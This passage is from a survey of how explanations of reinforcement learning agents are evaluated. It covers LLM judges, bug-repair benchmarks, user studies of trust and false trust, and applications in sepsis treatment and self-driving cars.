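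*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model can learn how an agent behaves from a record of its moves. The models received part of an agent's history and had to predict its next action, its previous action, or how the state would change. The tasks ranged from driving a car out of a valley to moving objects with a robot arm. In the car task, the models predicted actions with more than 75% accuracy, compared with a third for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a car building up momentum repeats the same action for many steps, so copying the last action might also do well. Accuracy was lower on harder tasks such as the robot arm.

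More history helped only up to a point. GPT-3.5 did best with the last five steps and GPT-4o with only one. Near the end of the car task, the agent always accelerated towards the goal, but the models predicted that it would slow down to avoid overshooting, however much history they were given. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models predict what a sensible agent would do rather than what this agent does. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it assumed that the "search" robot was clearing rubble.

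These models are old, and current ones would probably score much higher. But a better model may be more strongly biased toward the assumption, because it contains more information about good play. The risk is greatest when the agent is faulty, because the explainer will then give a plausible reason for a bad move.

### Another language model as the judge

Model checking works only in small, fully described environments, and human experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model grade the explanations. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compares these grades with human experts' grades on two scales from 0 to 2. *Soundness* is whether the text correctly explains what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal. *Fidelity* here means whether the text names the inputs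 that contributed most to the decision.

They estimated the contributions with integrated gradients, a method that traces how the network's output responds to each input. The explainer had these estimates in its prompt, so a high fidelity score means that it reported them correctly. The estimates themselves may still not describe the agent accurately. Kim, Mun and colleagues treat estimates of this kind as unproven until someone runs the agent on an edited state.

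Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, voted on scores for 198 explanations of moves in Lunar Lander. The result matched the experts' soundness score 76.3% of the time. However, the experts had given 148 of the explanations full marks for soundness, so a judge that always gave full marks would have matched them 74.7% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect, though the paper's abstract gives 0.77. The models were better at ranking the explainers than at grading individual explanations, so they are more useful for choosing a system than for approving each explanation it gives a user.

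The judges' mistakes matter more than the averages. They caught 66% of the unsound explanations and gave full marks to about 18% of them. When Belouadah and colleagues added more unsound explanations by inserting typical errors into good ones, the judges caught 80% of all the unsound explanations, old and new. The researchers attribute the increase to a better balance between good and unsound explanations, but the share of unsound explanations a judge catches need not depend on how many there are. If the judges treated the original 38 as before, they caught about 89% of the new ones, so the inserted errors were probably easier to spot than natural ones.

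The judges recognised only one of the 12 explanations that experts had marked as partly sound. Sometimes they penalised harmless differences in wording, such as "assists rightward movement" where the prompt had "increases". At other times, one accurate, well-written statement led them to overlook vague ones beside it. Judges from the same family as the explainer made fewer mistakes over wording, but this also suggests that judge and explainer may miss the same errors.

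Belouadah and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly criticise and rewrite its explanations, whose average soundness in Lunar Lander rose from 1.05 to 1.84. This seems to conflict with FAX, in which Kim, Mun and colleagues found that self-review didn't help. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. GPT-4o's prompt contained the rules about what each engine does, so the model could find its errors by rereading. A prompt doesn't contain the agent's behaviour in untried situations, which a model can learn only by running the agent.

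### Explanations that help to repair an agent

Another way to test explanations is to see how much they help someone fix a faulty agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for this called EvalXRL. The paper presents a design and hypotheses, but no results yet.

The organisers would break an agent on purpose and give it to a language model that writes code, along with one explanation method. The model could use the method as often as its budget allowed, change the agent and submit a repair. The score is

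repair score = (repaired − broken) ÷ (healthy − broken), cut off at 0 and 1

where each term is the agent's performance. If the healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The same coding model also tries the repair with no explanation method. If it reaches 0.5 that way, the method gets credit for only 0.25. A further run, in which the model reads a plain description of the fault, shows how much a perfect diagnosis would help.

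Some of the planned faults are hard to see in the code. One agent controls the cooling of a data centre with a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and another learned in summer weather but has to work in winter. In a treasure hunt, an agent has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that it would collect on its fourth move then counts for only 0.3³ × 10 = 0.27, so the agent takes an adjacent treasure worth 1 instead.

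Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a true symptom that isn't the cause. For example, an accurate report that the cooling agent reacts strongly to temperature could lead a programmer to examine the control rule when the sensor is at fault. That report would still get a perfect score on a test of faithfulness alone.

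The benchmark has a corresponding weakness, because a false explanation can lead to a successful repair by luck. It also measures how useful an explanation is to a programmer with the source code, whereas a fire officer can't retrain the robot and mostly needs to know when to overrule it. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method may help a language model without helping a person.

### When no reference answer exists

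For most agents in use, nobody has an exact model of the environment or a list of the agent's true reasons. If the agent can still run in a simulator, a tester can check claims about its reasons one at a time by editing the state and seeing how the agent behaves. The result covers only the situations tested, and Kim, Mun and colleagues warn that "verified" should not suggest the explanation is correct everywhere.

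A tester who has only logs can give the explainer the first part and hold back the rest. A predictor then guesses the agent's moves in the held-back part, once with the explanation and once without it. The most useful moments are those where rival explanations imply different moves, but the logs may contain none if two possible reasons always occur together.

Without a simulator or enough logs, an expert can still check part of an explanation. Lu and colleagues recommend that specialists review a language model's account of an agent before non-experts see it. A doctor can confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure and that the patient's pressure was high, but not that the agent recommended the drug for that reason. Agreement between several language models is little evidence of the agent's actual reason, because they may all explain the recommendation as if the agent had acted sensibly.

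If nobody can test a claim, the explanation should label it as untested or leave it out. The fire officer might read, "The robot went east. The heat reading is stronger there, but we have not tested whether this affected its choice."

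## Testing explanations on people without technical training

An explanation can describe the agent accurately and still not help its reader. A fire officer may misread it, or accept the robot's next mistake because the explanation sounded sensible. Researchers can detect these problems only by giving people explanations and recording how they use them.

### Opinions and performance

User studies measure opinions, performance, or both. Opinions include whether people like an explanation, trust the agent more, or feel that they understand it. Performance is what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the agent's next move, spotting a false statement, or overruling the agent when it is wrong.

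Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on opinions. Many call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it on its purpose or its intended audience. The paper proposes measures of performance, which it calls objective. (The word has another meaning in *XRL-Bench* (2024), where an objective evaluation involves no people at all.) Applied to the rescue robot, the main measures look like this:

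| Measure | Question for the fire officer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the robot go now? | Can be easy to guess, and the explanation must not mention the action |
| Goal | Did its designers train it to find survivors, map the building or save its battery? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to reach in the next few moves? | No agreed definition, so researchers have to label the answers by hand |
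| Changed situation | Which of these changes would make it go west? | Some explanations contain the answer |
| Joint task | How many survivors do the officer and the robot find together? | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Time | How long does the officer take to answer? | Varies a lot for unrelated reasons |

Whether people can predict an agent's next action is relatively easy to test, but it may have little practical value because an agent can take thousands of actions to reach one goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares explanations by whether people can use them to identify the agent's goal.

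Nothing on the list directly tests the fire officer's main decision, whether to accept a particular move. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) warns in its title that substitutes for real decisions can mislead, as can opinions. To test reliance, researchers can show the officer a mix of good and bad moves and count how many of each the officer accepts. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of good moves from 70% to 85%, and of bad moves from 40% to 55%. The officer now trusts the robot more but is no better at telling good moves from bad. If acceptance of bad moves had stayed at 40%, the explanation would have helped.

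Users' opinions of explanations are still worth collecting, since people may not read a text they strongly dislike. Gyevnar and Towers recommend checking whether these opinions match users' performance. A user who is confident but wrong after reading an explanation can be worse off than one who had no explanation.

### Whom to recruit and what to compare

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations, but researchers often recruit students or people paid to take part online, some of whom know a good deal about AI. A study of explanations meant for fire officers should recruit fire officers, ask about their experience with AI, and report results separately for those with and without that experience.

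How much participants know about the task also matters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that people who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation, while people who know nothing about the subject can't follow it. They therefore chose participants who could follow the explanations but probably could not solve the problems.

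A study needs several comparison groups to show what an explanation contributes:

- *No explanation.* This group shows how well people do by watching the robot and using common sense. Gyevnar and Towers recommend it for every study. They add that a plain description of the next action, such as "the robot will go east", can serve the same purpose and shows whether reasons add anything to it.
- *Text by a human expert.* If people do much better with the expert's text, the generated text has room to improve.
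- *A plausible but false explanation.* If a false text raises trust as much as a true one, people are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. The researchers should run this group only in a simulator and tell participants the truth afterwards.

The texts should also be of similar length, or a difference between groups may only reflect how much people had to read.

The groups have to be large enough. Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in correct decisions from 60 to 70%. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the usual approximation for the number of decisions in each group is

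n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two rates (0.65) and d is the difference (0.1). This gives 364 decisions. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the number must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ their correlation. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 710 decisions, or 36 people. Many published studies are smaller than this.

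### Feeling that one understands

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that readers like explanations in words. Its 128 participants saw seven technical charts, each explaining a model's predictions, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack. They saw the set twice, once with the charts alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol beside them, in random order. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

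With the text, average understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and average trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Both averages rose for all seven charts. The results were similar among the 75 people who passed every check for careless or dishonest answers. People who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained the most, although frequent users had less room to improve because their ratings started higher. The sample was unusual, since 59% said they used such tools at least weekly.

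Both measures are participants' own perceptions, and nobody tested whether they had read the charts correctly. The study also did not compare right predictions with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance, so it is unclear how closely they read it.

Some of the text also promoted the system, because the instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol asked for any known improvements in accuracy. For example, the text about a circuit board mentioned that charts of this kind had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. The circuit board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the largest in trust. Someone who reads that a tool works well has a reason to trust it without understanding the chart any better.

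Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove one caused the other, since each person gave both ratings on the same page.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measured performance as well as confidence. Its 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered version whether it could outrun a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

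With explanations, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations always came second.

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it contains information that also applies to the related question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme of free and cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the answer to another question about lunches. Explanations were less useful when the altered question changed a condition they did not cover. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, participants were right only 36% of the time without an explanation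 and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a convincing but irrelevant detail.

Language models that took the same test improved far more than people did. Across a wider set of explanations, the weaker of two models improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The HD-RL study of AI-written posts likewise found that a language model was a poor substitute for human readers.

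### Accepting wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI system. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each one eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

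One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of text: DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between the two acceptance rates, and the last column shows how often people found the text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

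| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also say that traces and one-sided arguments increased *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their figures do not support these claims. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. People who read the full trace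 accepted wrong answers no more often than those who saw only the answer, and the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as large as for people who read the two-sided arguments.

Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups. The lower rate for two-sided arguments is promising, but it could also be due to chance.

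The helpfulness ratings are clearer evidence of a problem, because finding a trace helpful was no sign of having judged the answer well. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may have made its trace seem more helpful. Participants also rated their understanding of how the AI reached its answer highest when they read the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards.

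False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it is hard to compare across studies. Readers of full traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. At those rates, if half the AI's answers are wrong, about 42% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the figure falls below 4%, even though people still accept more than half of the wrong answers they see. For a robot that is usually right, the share of bad moves that officers accept is a more useful measure.

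### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in explanations supporting a model's moral judgements. Each judgement was about a scene shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the judgement and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

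| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, probably because nothing in the text itself is wrong. They also seem to be the most common. When six models wrote explanations without any planted errors, another model found missing steps in roughly 56 to 68% of them. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since a writer can leave out what is obvious. But if an explanation left out an operator's tip that decided the robot's route, the text would still look complete.

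People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as for a sound explanation, while those who noticed one gave it 1.99. But the researchers did not control who noticed, and people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for mistakes.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cautious explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust and agreement hardly changed, so measuring only these would have missed the effect. The percentages appear to cover sound explanations as well as flawed ones, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for missing steps.

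The study asked all its participants to look for errors, and people reading an explanation normally would probably find fewer. Its participants had the picture and the text in front of them, so they could check each detail. They were much better at spotting invented details than the people who read about robots in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

### Reading raw reasoning traces

People find raw reasoning traces tiring. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text accompanying answers about which events happened at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations based on the traces, and short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts. For each kind, a separate group of 25 readers rated five examples.

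Readers rated DeepSeek-R1's traces lowest on every quality, with an average of about 3.4 out of 5. The summaries and post-hoc explanations scored between 4.2 and 4.6, and the program's traces between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers rated the mental demand of DeepSeek-R1's traces at 4.65 and their own frustration at 4.58, while no other kind of explanation scored above 3 on either measure.

Three of four small models answered most accurately after training on these same traces. A developer who wants accuracy may therefore have no reason to make traces readable, and Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for users separately.

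One of the qualities in the questionnaire was "faithfulness", which here meant that the reasoning had no gaps and fitted the facts in the passage. Readers can judge this, but they can't judge faithfulness in the usual sense.

A text can be useful even if people dislike reading it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people found full traces the least helpful of the four kinds of text, but they judged answers at least as well with full traces as with any other kind.

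Designers can also keep the whole trace and make it easier to navigate. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into labelled phases with short summaries, and readers could click on a phase to see the original text. In a study of 18 people, participants understood the traces more accurately and reported less effort with two such displays than with plain text. The comparison favoured the displays, though, because one question was about what share of the reasoning went into checking the answer, and the displays showed the size of each phase.

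### Text against pictures

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a system that answers questions about a reinforcement learning agent with pictures. Users can ask why the agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. The system fits a surrogate decision tree, finds the rule that applies, and draws it as a coloured line through the relevant features and their values. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken the other action and draws both rules together.

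The researchers compared these pictures with sentences produced by Hayes and Shah's method. Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, used both to study a simulated taxi. They rated the pictures significantly higher for ease of understanding, trust and mental effort, and all ten preferred them. Several gave up on the sentences. Among the questions students finished, "why" questions took an average of 98 seconds with sentences and 40 with pictures, while "when" questions took about 56 seconds with either.

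This result does not show that pictures are better than words. The sentences listed every condition that applied, while the pictures showed a single rule for a "why" question and the three most common rules for a "when" question. Participants using PolicyExplainer could also consult other panels. A fairer comparison would put the same short rule into a sentence. The study also didn't test understanding. Participants only said when they thought they had understood.

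Three HIV researchers with no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning also tried the system with an agent that recommends drug combinations. They found it easier to use than the text version, but one wanted more written notes on the pictures for people "who don't know computer science".

Other studies have favoured text. Admoni and colleagues found that participants preferred written summaries to video, and Truss and colleagues found that participants rated charts with text higher than charts alone. Together, the studies suggest that the amount of material matters at least as much as its form, and that a picture with a short caption may suit more people than either alone.

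### People with and without an AI background

The people who design explanations usually know more about AI than those who read them. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how this difference affects what readers take from an explanation. People with and without an AI background watched three robots. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed only its numerical action values.

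Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, reports that people without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. In the study by Cruz and colleagues, non-experts rated the usefulness of action values very low. The two studies asked about different things, and people can be impressed by a number even if they find it useless as an explanation.

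The numbers in the robot study were real. *Explainability Pitfalls* warns that a dishonest designer could show false ones to gain trust. Tests that include false explanations should therefore try made-up numbers as well as made-up reasons.

Both groups also liked explanations that seemed human but disagreed about what made them seem human, according to a summary by He (2021). Both found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended. An engineer's reaction to an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how a fire officer will read it.

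### From single answers to agents that act over time

The studies of PolicyExplainer and of the three robots concern agents that act over time, but most of the newer evidence does not. The experiments on predicting GPT-4, false trust and reasoning traces all used questions with a single answer. Park and colleagues used single moral judgements, and Truss and colleagues studied charts that explained predictions.

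The difference between readers' opinions of explanations and their performance with them probably applies to agents too, since it depends mainly on the reader, and Zhang and colleagues found it with robots. The size of each effect is much less likely to carry over.

A user can often check an agent's explanation against what happens next. If the robot says there is a survivor to the east but finds an empty room, the officer can trust its next explanation less. Someone who judges eight unrelated exam answers without seeing the solutions gets no such feedback. But feedback isn't always enough. Participants in the study by Anderson and colleagues saw the agent's choice after every prediction and did not improve. When rewards are delayed, a bad move may also look harmless until long after the officer has accepted it.

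Users of an agent may also have less time to read than study participants. Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens for one small model's traces on mathematical questions. A fire officer can't read that much at each junction, so the benefit of full traces in the false trust study may disappear in a rescue. Somebody who reads a short explanation at every turn may stop paying attention after the first few, which wouldn't show up in a study that gives each person only one explanation.

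The two-sided arguments would be fairly easy to adapt, because the template for reward decomposition already includes both the risk of collision and the prospects with survivors. Researchers could show officers equal numbers of good and bad moves in a simulator, explained either with the template's sentence or with one that mentions only the survivors. They could then count how many bad moves the officers accept with each explanation.

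## Use in medicine, driving and other practical work

In a test much like the one suggested for fire officers, researchers gave intensive care doctors safe and unsafe advice on treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The test took place in a simulated ward, and the researchers recorded which recommendations the doctors would have stopped. The best-known reinforcement learning system that gives such advice is the AI Clinician.

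### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A doctor reads the recommendation and decides what to give. A convincing but false reason for a wrong dose could lead the doctor to give it, and serious under- or overdosing can be fatal.

The system learned from past hospital records, without experimenting on patients. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, describe the procedure:

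1. Software divides each patient's record into four-hour periods.
2. It sorts the periods into 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results. Each group is a state.
3. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors give 25 possible actions.
4. The system receives a reward when a patient survives and a penalty when one dies.
5. An algorithm estimates the value of each action in each state and picks the highest.

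All patients in a group receive the same recommendation. An explanation can therefore cover why a patient belongs to the group or how past patients in it fared, but the recommendation is not based on anything else about the patient.

Old records can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed the AI Clinician. Its designers estimated this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the system would have:

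estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here R is 100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died, and w is larger when the treatment matched the system's policy more closely. Suppose two survivors have weights of 0.9 and 0.6, and a patient who died has a weight of 0.1. The estimate is (90 + 60 − 10) ÷ 1.6 = 87.5.

This method can overrate a bad policy. For a policy of never giving either drug, only patients who received neither would count. These were the healthiest patients, so the policy can score higher than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply to critics who raised this problem. They argue that the problem does not explain the AI Clinician's results, because the system recommends higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors gave.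 They also state that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. An explanation such as "patients treated this way survive more often" would be no more certain than these estimates.

The system has since moved towards hospital trials. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in two British hospital organisations, first in "shadow mode", where doctors on duty do not see its output, and later with its recommendations shown to them. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a trial register entry, covers a follow-on study with 64 planned participants. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the entry lists its status as unknown.

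### How doctors responded to the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients while thinking aloud. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. They saw only a recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a chart of five important measurements for the third, and a recommendation with a chart that ranked five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers chose cases in which the system's advice differed from common practice.

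The chart of measurements raised the advice's usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this increase may reflect growing familiarity, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. Neither chart changed how often clinicians followed the advice. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without a chart, and 33% of the time when they had not seen a recommendation.

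| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice fully when unsure and otherwise rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Negotiation is sensible, but explanations based on action values are accurate only if the doctor follows the whole recommendation. If a doctor gives the fluids but postpones the vasopressors, the displayed value no longer describes the patient's treatment.

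The chart of measurements also showed why the patient belonged to a group, but doctors were asking why one treatment was better for that group. One clinician wanted to know why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. The chart did not explain this, and the clinician went against the advice.

Better wording would not have removed every objection. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient, for example by ultrasound, to get information the system did not have. Another objected that a dose of 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

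Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured the exact doses that 86 doctors prescribed with no advice, with other doctors' doses, with the AI's dose, or with the AI's dose and a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. Fluid prescriptions differed from those made without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour with the AI's dose and 85 ml with the explanation added, so the explanation had no visible extra effect. Other doctors' doses produced a difference of 70 ml, which was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation between doctors may account for much of these differences.

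Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. But nobody knew the right doses, so the study could not distinguish doctors who read the explanation and sensibly rejected the advice from those who ignored both.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, dealt with this by writing the recommendations themselves and making some clearly dangerous. This was the simulated ward study, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each of 38 doctors received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with four kinds of explanation on the screen. One described in words how much higher the recommended action's value was than that of the alternatives.

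The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion. Every doctor saw the explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but mostly at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 75 times in safe cases and 94 times in unsafe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The explanations appeared together, so the results cannot show whether the written one helped.

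In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) state that no system for recommending sepsis treatments has entered practice. They tried other kinds of information with 25 doctors, using a model that finds similar past patients and does not learn by reward. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six doctors without AI. Mentioning an option can influence a doctor, whatever reason is given for it.

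### A sepsis policy that relied on the previous dose

A policy with excellent results can still base its decisions on reasons that a doctor would not accept. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studied a policy trained on a simplified model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. COOL-MC's model checker calculated that the best possible policy in this model would save 87.5% of patients and the worst 63.3%.

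Gross first trained a neural network to imitate the best policy, then continued with reinforcement learning while software replaced any action that was not optimal. The finished network saved 87.5% of patients, the highest possible share.

Gross then removed one input at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival most. In another test, Gross shuffled the values of one input between states and checked whether the network's decisions changed. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

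The result could also have a simpler cause. The model contains only 716 patient states, each with a fixed set of 47 measurements. The network may be using the previous dose partly as a label to identify the current state, much like the even room numbers in the rescue robot's hospital. In either case, the rule could fail with real patients.

A language model asked to explain this policy would probably mention blood pressure or organ failure, because doctors consider these when they choose a dose. The explanation would sound right, and nobody would have a reason to doubt it given the network's perfect score. A more faithful explanation would be "This recommendation depends mainly on how much fluid the patient received in the last four hours." A doctor whose patient had just arrived with incomplete records would then know to be cautious about the recommendation.

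Gross's method ranks inputs and does not produce sentences, and Gross leaves involving clinicians to future work. The model is a benchmark for comparing algorithms, and its designers warn against using it to guide medical practice.

### Explanations for passengers

In a self-driving car, the agent chooses the speed and path and explains its choices to a passenger. A false explanation could lead the passenger to interrupt a safe manoeuvre or let a dangerous one continue. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research in which explaining why a vehicle acts improved understanding and trust more than only describing the action.

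Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effects of wrong explanations. Their 232 participants, with an average age of 24, watched short videos of a simulated car with spoken and written explanations. Each person saw nine driving scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. The car drove correctly in all of them.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes the same study, gives participants' average confidence in the car's driving on a scale that runs to 10:

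| Explanation | Confidence in the driving |
|---|---|
| Right action and right reason | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone caused almost two-thirds of the total drop. Errors also lowered participants' comfort, willingness to rely on the car and satisfaction with the explanation. The effects were greater when the situation seemed more harmful. Participants saw the same scene three times, which may have made the errors more noticeable than on a real journey.

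Whether passengers are right to lose confidence depends on how the car produces its explanations, which they have no way to know. If the text reports what the driving system detected, a mention of a nonexistent cyclist is a sign of faulty perception. If a separate language model added the cyclist, the driving may still be good.

These passengers could also compare each explanation with what they saw on the road. If the car said "I am slowing for the pedestrian" and a pedestrian was there, they would have had no reason to object, even if the car had slowed for something else. The study therefore shows that passengers react badly to errors they can see, which gives developers much more reason to make explanations match the scene than to make them match the car's actual decision.

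Blind passengers cannot make even this comparison. In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described trusting drivers and strangers as a normal part of travel. Their trust had limits, though, and the study calls timely explanations critical to keeping it. These passengers depend most on the explanation, and they might not notice if it mentioned a cyclist who wasn't there.

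Kaufman and colleagues note that Tesla and Waymo already have interfaces that communicate with people in their cars. Systems that fully explain a reinforcement learning agent's driving are at an earlier stage. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) presents one as a proof of concept in a traffic simulator. The Pinocchio planner's results also come from driving scenes, not passengers.

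In a system by Braoui and colleagues, a passenger asks for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop, and a policy trained with rewards sets the speed. One language model interprets the request, and another compares it with the traffic and the car's action. If the request conflicts with these, as when the passenger wants to go faster but the light is red, a third language model writes a short, reassuring explanation.

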